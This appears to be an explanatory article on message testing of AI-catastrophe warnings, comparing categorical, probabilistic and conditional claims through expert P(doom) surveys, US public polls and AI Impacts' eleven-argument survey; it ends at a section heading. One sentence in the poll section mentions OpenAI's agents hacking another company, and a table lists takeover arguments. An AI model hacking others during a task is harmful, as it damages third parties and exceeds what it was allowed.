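# Message tests of certain and hedged claims about AI catastrophe

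## The three kinds of claim and how a message test works

A message test is a study in which researchers show people a text or a video and measure how they react to it, or how far it changes their views. Political campaigns and advertisers use such tests to choose between wordings. So do groups that warn of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), by which they mean human extinction or a disaster on that scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) recounts that many well-known AI scientists backed such warnings in May 2023 by signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

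Anyone passing on that warning has to decide how certain to sound. A campaigner can tell the public that AI will destroy humanity, that it might, or that it will if somebody builds a particular kind of system. A flat warning may sound urgent or cranky, and a hedged one may sound honest or not very alarming.

### Categorical, probabilistic and conditional claims

A categorical claim is an unhedged statement that the catastrophe will happen. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), a survey that the research firm Public First ran for Politico in September 2026 let people answer that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. That answer is very close to categorical, since "almost" is only a slight hedge.

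A probabilistic claim gives the catastrophe some chance of happening, in words or as a number. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, used words when he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His former colleague Evan Hubinger gave a number, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and in both the tone is much stronger than the claim. "Earnestly" describes how firmly people hold the belief, but the belief is only that the catastrophe could happen. Words also leave the size of the risk open. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano speaks of "meaningful risk", which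 one listener may take to mean 2% and another 40%.

Insiders call a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe their P(doom). Field cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A P(doom) of 99% is a probability, but few listeners would take it as a hedge.

A conditional claim is a statement of what follows if some condition holds. The best-known example is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* explains that "it" is superhuman AI made with present methods. The title is unhedged about what happens if anyone builds such an AI, but leaves open whether anyone will.

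The link can also be uncertain. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown; the figure comes second-hand, through *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Some researchers collect estimates under two conditions side by side. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, first on the assumption of business as usual and then on the assumption of pragmatic mitigations. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in the first case, and only five stayed above 10% in the second. (Catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction.)

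A little arithmetic connects the conditional claim to the forecast. If the disaster can come about only through the building of the system, then

P(disaster) = P(built) × P(disaster if built)

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superhuman AI and a 95% chance that everyone dies if they do. Her forecast is 50% × 95% = 47.5%. Ben agrees about the 95% but thinks governments will almost certainly step in, so he puts the chance of building at 10%. His forecast is 9.5%. Both believe the claim in the book's title with 95% confidence, but a pollster who asked for their P(doom) would record very different answers.

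Two people can also reach the same forecast from different estimates. Carla thinks superhuman AI is 95% likely to arrive and, if it does, 10% likely to kill everyone. Her forecast is therefore 9.5%, the same as Ben's, although she disagrees with him on both estimates. A low P(doom) may rest on confidence in the technology or on confidence that someone will stop it. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that some optimistic forecasts surely assume a ban or heavy regulation, and that it would be perverse to cite them as a reason not to regulate. This matters to campaigners because they aim to lower P(built). If they succeed, a categorical forecast turns out false, but the conditional claim can still be true.

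### Where the 5% figure comes from

Campaigners who prefer a number often take one from experts, and for several years the usual choice was "about 5%". It comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. Separately, the survey team told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist and asked about its long-run effects. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

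| What the researchers asked for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Probability of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Probability that future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
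| Probability that the long-run impact is extremely bad (e.g. human extinction), assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The 5% is a median, so half of the respondents gave that figure or more, and it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The answers varied very widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which used the 1,321 answers as a benchmark for chatbots, reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

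The answers are also not fully consistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median estimate was higher. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a mechanism may have made the danger easier to picture. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, citing an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Estimates were much lower when people saw example odds of rare events.

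Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected especially to those that assume HLMI. That objection applies to the last row of the table, but the three extinction questions, including the one behind the headline figure, don't assume HLMI. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had funding from the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, and that the list of venues left out AI ethics conferences. Grace replied that there should be at least one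 survey of whether researchers consider the risk real, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she attributed some of the criticism to misunderstandings of the method.

A group at University College London objected to asking for probabilities at all. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that a request for a forecast hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and let them answer in their own words what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. This is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers lie awake over. It does not refute the 5%, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. (The response rate was 7.6%, about half that of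 the survey they criticise.)

The 5% is no longer AI Impacts' latest number. The group collected a fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis and a response rate of 10%. Saying that the median has doubled would be accurate but a bit misleading, because the mean rose by only about two points. People answer in round numbers, and across the three extinction questions 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so a small shift of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. AI Impacts also thinks that the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

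A campaigner needs a message test to find out how the number affects people who hear it, and some kinds of test can prove much more than others.

### From agreement polls to randomized experiments

Agreement polls are the weakest evidence about a message. A pollster reads out a claim and asks whether people agree with it, or offers several and asks which is closest to their view. This measures how many people hold a belief, or are willing to say they do, but not how hearing the claim affects them, because the pollster has no record of their earlier views. Most people may agree with a claim because they already believed it, and repeating it would then do little for a campaign.

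Researchers sometimes show people an argument and ask how convincing they find it, or whether it makes them more likely to support some policy. These ratings of persuasiveness at least concern the message, but they rely on people to notice their own changes of mind, which people are not good at. Someone who already agreed will tend to call the argument persuasive, and someone who dislikes the speaker will deny having changed their mind.

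In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same question twice, with the message in between. This measures how much their answers changed, but the message may not have caused the change. If weeks pass between the two interviews, the news could have caused it. Public First conducted its poll on 13–15 September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation and a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a slower pace of development. A before-and-after study spanning those events would have measured the effect of the headlines along with that of the message. If only minutes pass, the news can't explain the change, and the main worry becomes a demand effect, in which people who see a question, then a warning, then the same question again guess which answer the researcher hopes for and give it.

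In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down while a script plays, giving the researcher a running trace of their reactions. The trace can show the sentence at which approval starts to fall, which interviews before and after the script cannot. But approval in the moment is different from belief, and the reaction to each sentence can be affected by the one before it. If the dials drop at "everyone dies", the cause may be the claim, the speaker's voice or the preceding line. A dial test gives no better evidence than a before-and-after study of whether a message changed anyone's mind, and usually gives weaker evidence.

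A randomized experiment with a control group can answer that question. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of several groups, called arms. One arm sees the message, while the control group sees nothing or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in age, politics, prior fear of AI and exposure to the week's news, so a difference between them afterwards comes from the message or from luck. Statistical tests can estimate how large a difference luck could plausibly produce. Demand effects shrink, but may not disappear, if the control group reads a similar-looking text before answering the same questions.

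Field's survey of 111 AI experts includes a small experiment of this kind. Each expert read one of four texts: computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the fears about AI, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article on AI that left out extinction and served as the baseline. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The design can show that one text changed the experts' ratings more than another, but not why, because the texts differ in author, subject and vividness.

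### Outcomes, effects and sample sizes

An experiment's result depends on which outcome is measured. The usual outcomes are concern about the risk, the credibility of the message or its source, support for a policy, and intention to act, for example by writing to a politician. A message that raises concern does not necessarily raise the others.

A good result on one of these outcomes can easily come with a poor result on another. Someone who vaguely assumed a 30% risk and then reads that experts say 5% may find the message credible and become less worried. A claim of certain doom may frighten people but also persuade them that there is no point in writing to anyone. Policy support can stay flat because it was already high. Even among experts, seeing a serious risk does not always mean wanting to slow AI down. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' fourth survey, half of the researchers put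 the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, yet only 34% preferred slower AI progress, and the same share preferred faster progress. A campaigner therefore needs to know which outcome a test measured before relying on its result.

For whichever outcome the researchers choose, the persuasion effect is a difference in means:

persuasion effect = average outcome in the message arm − average outcome in the control group

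With a yes/no outcome, the average is the share who say yes. If 65% of the message arm support a treaty on AI and 60% of the control group do, the effect is 5 percentage points. The averages should include everyone assigned to each arm, even people who skipped the video, because dropping them would lose the comparability that random assignment provides.

Small effects need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between shares p1 and p2, at the conventional 5% significance level, a test needs roughly this many people in each arm:

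n per arm = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of detection, or power, at 80%. The bracket measures how much yes/no answers vary from person to person. For 60% against 65%, it is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675. Dividing by 0.05² gives 187, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,470 people per arm, or just under 3,000 in all. For 60% against 62%, the test needs about 9,300 per arm, because the formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample.

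Splitting Field's 111 experts among four texts gives about 28 per arm. With a yes/no outcome measured once, a test that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more. Having the experts rate the same statements before and after reading would make smaller gaps detectable, since each expert would serve partly as their own baseline, but an effect of two or three points would still be far too small to detect.

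## Polls that ask how likely AI is to destroy humanity

Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico shows how much a headline figure can depend on adding different answers together. The poll surveyed 2,064 US adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Respondents chose between levels of risk. Most English-language reports gave only the three highest levels, but Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* lists the rest.

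| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Share | Share choosing this level or a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% |
| Very small risk | 15% | 78% |
| No risk | 7% | 85% |
| Could not answer | 15% | |

### How three answers became 63%

Politico summarized the result as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", a line that appears in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 63% is the sum of the top three rows, so it combines the nearly categorical answer with "moderate risk", which is as vague as Christiano's "meaningful risk". Asking for a number would remove that ambiguity, but AI Impacts found that stated probabilities depend on whether people answer with a slider or with buttons. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting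 Hurt?* was more careful, reporting that 63% saw "at least" a moderate risk and then giving the two higher answers separately.

The word "could" doesn't really match a cut-off at "moderate" either, because someone who sees a very small risk also thinks that AI could destroy humanity. Strictly speaking, the word covers 78% of respondents. A campaigner could truthfully quote 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% from the same answers, depending on how certain a belief they wanted to describe. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, claims more than any of these figures support, because the question was about the size of a risk, and people can think a risk moderate without being terrified.

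Even the top answer can be read in two ways. Landymore writes that 17% are almost certain that AI "could" wipe everyone out, while The Blaze says they believe it almost certainly will. Someone can hold the first belief without the second, just as a homeowner can be almost certain that the house could burn down without expecting it to. Since the answer is at the top of a scale of risk, one step above "significant", most people who chose it probably took it in the stronger sense. But some may not have, in which case fewer than 17% believe that AI will almost certainly wipe everyone out.

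Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's breakdown shows that almost all of this gap comes from the middle of the scale, where 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose "significant risk". In both groups, 17% chose "almost certain".

Public First also asked what should happen next, and 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits, and 22% did not know. Even if everyone in the "almost certain" group wanted a pause, at least 31% of the public wanted one without being almost certain of disaster. Near-certainty doesn't explain the party gap on this question either, since Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

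Support for slowing AI down depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, in which 55% of 1,277 adults thought that slowing development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September wanted to stop AI completely, and that slowing it down was a more popular answer. "Pause", "slow down" and "stop" are different policies, so a campaigner who cites support for one as support for another has weak evidence.

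### Other questions and other samples

In October 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI regulation, released a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters. In Iowa, 65% agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity", as did 61% in Michigan and 60% in Ohio, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. A majority of Republicans agreed in each state.

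That statement contains three hedges ("could", "eventually" and "a risk"), and a person who thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster in the next century can agree with it. One would expect it to attract far more people than "moderate risk or higher", yet the two figures are nearly the same. It would be a mistake to conclude that the wording makes no difference, because several other things changed along with it:

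- **Sample.** Data for Progress interviewed likely voters in three Midwestern states, while Public First interviewed adults across the country, including many who don't vote.
- **Sponsor.** Guardrails Action used the results to warn candidates against taking money from the AI industry. A sponsor with a cause can't dictate the answers, but it can choose the questions and which results to publicise. This survey also asked about technology executives' spending on elections, and if those questions came first, they may have put people in a suspicious mood.
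- **Answer scale.** The reported result is agreement with a statement, whereas Public First had people pick a level of risk. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which inflates agreement, and a list of levels avoids that problem.

Any of these could have raised or lowered the figure by several points, and nobody can work out from the totals how much each contributed.

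Fewer people tend to agree when a question asks for more than a possibility. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed at the start of June said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Extinction came last among the AI risks in that poll, behind hacking of secure systems (73%), elimination of many jobs (65%) and increased inequality (54%). Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%), whereas the parties were level on Public First's "almost certain".

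The highest figure from these weeks comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The question was about concern rather than likelihood, and a person who puts the chance at 2% may still be concerned, given what is at stake. Rethink Priorities, a research group, noticed the same difficulty in 2023 with a YouGov question about concern that AI might end the human race. Respondents could take it as asking how probable the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

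Some polls also ask about conditional claims. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. That is about three times the share that answered "almost certain" in Public First's poll, but "significant harm" is much milder than destruction. The condition also accounts for much of the result, because safeguards are there to prevent harm and many people would expect harm without them, whatever they thought of AI. Like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the answer leaves open how likely the condition is.

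### The extinction polls of 2023

Rethink Priorities had already shown how much a deadline matters. In April 2023 it polled 2,444 US adults and weighted the answers to represent the population. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, but 22% thought so for 50 years. YouGov had recently asked a similar question without a deadline, and 17% answered "very likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely". The answer options differed, so the deadline may not account for the whole gap. Still, a question without a deadline lets people count dangers they expect only in the distant future.

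Politico's phrase "one day" suggests that its question also had no time limit. Comparing its 63% with the 9% from 2023 would therefore greatly exaggerate how much public alarm has grown. Opinion may well have shifted, particularly after a summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, but these questions are too different to measure the change.

People may also hide what they think. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many Americans believed that extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. Some respondents may have held the belief but feared looking unhinged, although the researchers note that people may have overestimated how alarmed others were. If embarrassment plays a part, it would presumably reduce agreement that AI "will" destroy humanity more than agreement that it "could".

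Later that year the group polled Americans on the extinction statement that AI scientists had signed in May. The statement, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". About 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. This result is often useful to campaigners, but it measures belief about priorities, and the statement gives no probability of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may agree because they consider 1% far too high, while someone who puts it at 20% may disagree because they think nuclear war is more likely.

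For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample, asked people to explain their answers and sorted the objections by theme. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36% wrote that other priorities were more important, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought that AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups trusted humans to keep control of AI (8.8%) or pointed to its benefits (8.8%). Those who explicitly rejected extinction therefore made up about 7% of the whole sample.

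One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others made the same comparison, and many brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to say that something else mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). When the April poll asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which let respondents choose up to three likely causes, 55% included nuclear war, still well ahead of climate change and pandemics.

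Rethink Priorities is cautious about concluding that campaigners should leave nuclear war out, though that is the obvious lesson. Comparing AI to another threat may provoke people who care about that threat or find the comparison absurd, but it also makes clear that the warning is about mass death rather than lost jobs. People who reject the comparison may still come away thinking that AI is a serious danger. Only an experiment that showed some people the full statement and others the statement without its last clause could settle whether the comparison helps.

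The "not yet" answers have more to do with certainty. People who gave them could accept that AI might someday cause a catastrophe and still see no reason to make it a priority now. A more confident forecast would not necessarily answer their objection, which is about timing. Rethink Priorities suggests arguing that preparations have to start well in advance, which works whether the catastrophe is certain or only possible.

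### Why agreement does not show which message persuades

Anyone who believes that AI will destroy humanity must also believe that it could, so if people answer consistently, "could" always gets at least as much agreement as "will". Higher agreement with "could" therefore shows only that the weaker claim is easier to accept, not that the public prefers hedged warnings.

A claim can also change people's minds without winning their agreement. Suppose Dana puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One campaigner tells her that AI could destroy humanity. She agrees, because she already thought so, and her estimate stays at 5%. Another tells her that AI will destroy humanity. She thinks this is far too strong, but it unsettles her that an informed person believes it, and she raises her estimate to 15%. A pollster would record agreement with the first message and disagreement with the second, although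 only the second changed her mind. Dana might instead decide that the second campaigner is a crank and pay less attention to the next warning. The polls are consistent with either reaction.

About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. These figures don't distinguish leaders who say "will" from leaders who say "could", so they don't show which wording people trust more.

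Rethink Priorities found that people who expected extinction within 50 years were more likely to support a pause in AI research, but the link with support for regulation was not robust. The first finding suggests that a message that raised people's estimates of the risk might also raise support for a pause. It is limited evidence, though, because general distrust of technology could produce both opinions, and then changing one would not change the other.

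People can also think extinction likely without ranking AI among their top issues. In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so without listing AI among their two most important issues. The headline said that these voters "don't care", which is unfair, since a person can care about more than two issues. Only 6% of voters listed AI, and most of them, about 4% of all voters, did not say that extinction was likely. A campaign that moved people from "could" to "likely" might gain very little if they kept basing their votes on prices.

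Pollsters can remove some of the confusion with a split sample, giving one wording to a random half of respondents and another to the rest, with the same date, sponsor and answer scale for both. If one half saw "will" and the other saw "could", the difference would show how much certainty lowers agreement. It wouldn't show which wording persuades, because Dana would still say no to "will" and yes to "could". To learn that, the pollster would have to add a control group and ask everyone afterwards how likely they think the catastrophe is.

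## AI Impacts' test of eleven arguments

In 2024 AI Impacts ran a small survey that asked people for their P(doom) before and after reading an argument or a control text. The survey did not compare certain wording ("will") with hedged wording ("could"), but one of its eleven arguments relied on a probability, experts' 5% figure, and that argument was the worst at raising people's estimates.

### How the survey worked

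AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results. Katja Grace, first author of the group's 2023 expert survey, and Nathan Young had compiled ten arguments that AI threatens humanity. They wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. The first results confused them, so they ran four rounds, with about 570 people in total and 500 in the main round. They recruited Americans through Positly, an online service for finding study participants.

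Each participant first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered" (P(doom)). They then read one of eleven arguments (the ten real ones and a control), said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated P(doom) again.

The question is conditional, so Anna and Ben, who disagreed only about whether anyone would build superhuman AI, would give the same answer. It also describes a less extreme outcome than the expert surveys did, which asked about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction.

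Grace and Young don't explain how they decided who read which argument. A reply under AI Impacts' post uses the word "pseudorandom", but apparently to describe how participants were recruited. If a computer assigned the arguments at random, the survey was a randomized experiment. If not, differences between the groups of readers may explain some of the differences in the arguments' results.

### A small rise, and a music argument that scored well

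Before reading anything, people gave an average P(doom) of 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main round, 20% gave a higher figure after reading, 15% a lower one and 65% the same one. Among those who read a real argument, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

That is roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If each person who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold. AI Impacts also did not subtract the change in the control group, so the 1.3 points are a before-and-after change and do not isolate the effect of persuasion.

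AI Impacts introduced the control text, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Eight of the ten real arguments raised P(doom) more than the control did, but only two of the ten were rated more compelling. All eleven average ratings for compellingness fell between 2 and 3, so the differences were small.

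Some people may have rated the music text highly because it is a decent argument that AI will make music, and others may have picked a number without much thought. A campaigner who chose texts by their ratings would still have preferred the music argument to eight arguments about the fate of humanity. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their P(doom) from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts found that ratings and changes in P(doom) looked loosely related. Part of the mismatch may be noise in the probabilities, but the music result is a good reason to measure what people believe afterwards instead of relying on ratings.

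### Which arguments did best

The table groups the arguments by how well they raised P(doom) and gives their conclusions as worded in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The order within each group is arbitrary.

| Result | Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | People whom AI makes far more powerful may choose futures that most others find catastrophic |
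| Best | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads dangerous technologies, so it poses an existential risk |
| Best | Loss of control via speed | Events could become too fast for human choice, and the future would then probably be bad |
| Middle | Second species | AI will dominate humans |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | AIs will control the future and direct it against human welfare |
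| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | Humans will lose control if AI makes most decisions, and the future will then probably be bad |
| Poor | Powerful black boxes | Machines that nobody understands may have catastrophic consequences |
| Poor | Large impacts | AI will have very large impacts, which generally raise the chance of large risks |
| Poor | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can produce results that nobody wants |
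| Poor | Control | AI might contribute substantially to music production |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Typical experts often put about 5% on extinction or similar disempowerment |

The two most certain conclusions, that AI will dominate humans and that AIs will control the future, ranked in the middle, while conclusions with "may" ranked both at the top and near the bottom. The ranking therefore shows no sign that certainty helps or hurts. Subject matter looks more important, since AI Impacts notes that the top three arguments concern ordinary human processes getting out of hand and the middle three concern dangerous new agents. But the arguments differ in both subject and certainty, which could hide a real effect of certainty.

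An even split would have given each argument about 45 readers. If 20% of the control readers moved up, the sample-size formula implies that groups of 45 could reliably show an argument was better only if about 47% of its readers moved up. If all eleven arguments were equally good, the expert one would still come last by chance about 9% of the time. The arguments that Grace and Young had thought weakest did roughly worst, which is some evidence that the ranking isn't all noise. They call the survey a "small and scrappy poll" and say that they did no careful analysis or error checking. They also tried only one wording of each argument, so a good argument could have done badly because it was poorly worded.

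### Why quoting experts at 5% may lower P(doom)

Grace was surprised that expert opinion did worst, since people constantly use it in public to justify concern about extinction. A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested that the wording, which the reader quotes as "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)", had shifted people towards 5%, an effect called anchoring.

Suppose Erik starts at 24% and Fatima at 1%, and both then learn that experts say 5%. Erik has a reason to go down, and Fatima has a reason to go up. If each of them moves some fraction w of the way towards the experts, then

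new answer = old answer + w × (5% − old answer)

With w = 1/3, Erik's answer falls to about 17.7% and Fatima's rises to about 2.3%. If everyone in a group has the same w, the group's average answer changes by w × (5% − average starting answer). An average that starts at 24% would fall by about 6.3 points with w = 1/3. Even with w = 1/10, it would fall by 1.9 points, more than the 1.3 points that the real arguments added on average.

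Erik and Fatima may both be rational. Anchoring usually means moving towards a number whether or not it is informative, but a sensible person who trusts experts would also move towards the experts' estimate. The survey cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

AI Impacts published its data, so anyone can check whether people who started below 5% raised their answers after reading the expert argument while those who started above 5% lowered theirs. They would need to compare these changes with the control group's, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, whatever they read in between. About 45 people read the expert argument, so the check would be rough at best.

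It isn't entirely clear that everyone saw 5%, either. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), which first set out the list, gave the experts' figure as "0.4% to 5%". If participants read that range, the downward pull would have been stronger.

Anchoring may not fully explain why expert opinion came last. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, voted on whether they found each argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* compelling, and expert opinion came last with them too. They were not revising a probability, so anchoring cannot easily explain their votes. One commenter said that AI experts had a terrible record on the subject, and another that what experts think is not what makes AI dangerous. These readers know far more about the arguments than most people do, and a third commenter thought that expert opinion was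 an argument for the uninformed. Still, some of the public may distrust expert forecasts for similar reasons.

If the anchoring account is right, a numerical hedge can alarm people who had assumed the risk was negligible and reassure people who were already worried. Replacing 5% with the 10% median from AI Impacts' latest expert survey wouldn't solve the problem, because 10% is still well below this sample's average of 24%. A figure like the 70% attributed to Williams might raise most people's estimates, or they might dismiss it as absurd. AI Impacts didn't test a higher figure, a named expert, or the same sentence with "a serious chance" in place of the number, so it's unclear whether the problem was the use of a number, the size of the number or the appeal to experts.

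A campaign that lowers people's P(doom) has not necessarily failed. A reader of AI Impacts' list suggested that a credible but unlikely threat may still be worth working hard to prevent. Erik might end up at 17.7% but be more willing to support regulation, because he now knows that experts take his vague worry seriously. The survey had no questions about policy or concern, so it cannot show whether this happens. How people react to a number may also depend on what it is compared with. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That comparison could make 10% sound intolerable to someone whose own estimate was 24%, but AI Impacts did not test such comparisons.

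### Sliders, text boxes and buttons

The reader who suggested anchoring also suspected that people overstate their P(doom), because the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a 1-in-9 chance of extinction. If people do overstate it, 5% could be below the number Erik gave but above the one he actually believes.

The answer format affected the numbers. Participants typed a figure into a text box, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range, and those with buttons gave substantially lower starting answers. Young thinks, and Grace agrees, that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable.

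People with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions, than people with buttons or text boxes. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to choose the same number again on a slider without remembering it, in which case some people who changed their answers had not changed their minds. She was surprised that people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people with text boxes, since a button covers a wide range, such as 5–25%, and hides any change within it.

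Converting the buttons back into percentages creates a further problem. To calculate averages, AI Impacts gave each button a value of roughly the geometric mean of its range, so 5–25% became √(5 × 25), or about 11.2%, and 1–5% became about 2.2%. Someone who moved from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button therefore counted as a rise of 9 points, even if their estimate only went from 4% to 6%. If one in seven people did this and the rest didn't change their answers, the average would rise by about 1.3 points, as much as the whole effect of the real arguments. The median starting answer of 11% is also close to the value of the 5–25% button, so it may mean that the median respondent clicked that button, not that they believed the risk was 11%.

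### What happened when people saw counterarguments

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. The second species argument, for example, came with the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Of the people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of the 21 said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the second and fourth rounds, Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, and P(doom) rose overall.

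If moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 7 would happen about once in 80 tries, so the fall was probably not due to chance. The evidence that counterarguments caused the fall is weaker, because Grace and Young compared rounds with different people in each rather than showing counterarguments to a random half of one sample.

Campaigners can sound less certain by admitting objections, but unlike saying "could" or "5%", this gives people specific reasons for doubt. The fall in P(doom) therefore doesn't show that a plain hedge would have the same effect. The fall may also depend on the objections coming last. The reader who proposed the anchoring account suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection, or might just reverse the change in P(doom) again.

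## The Oxford experiment with fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

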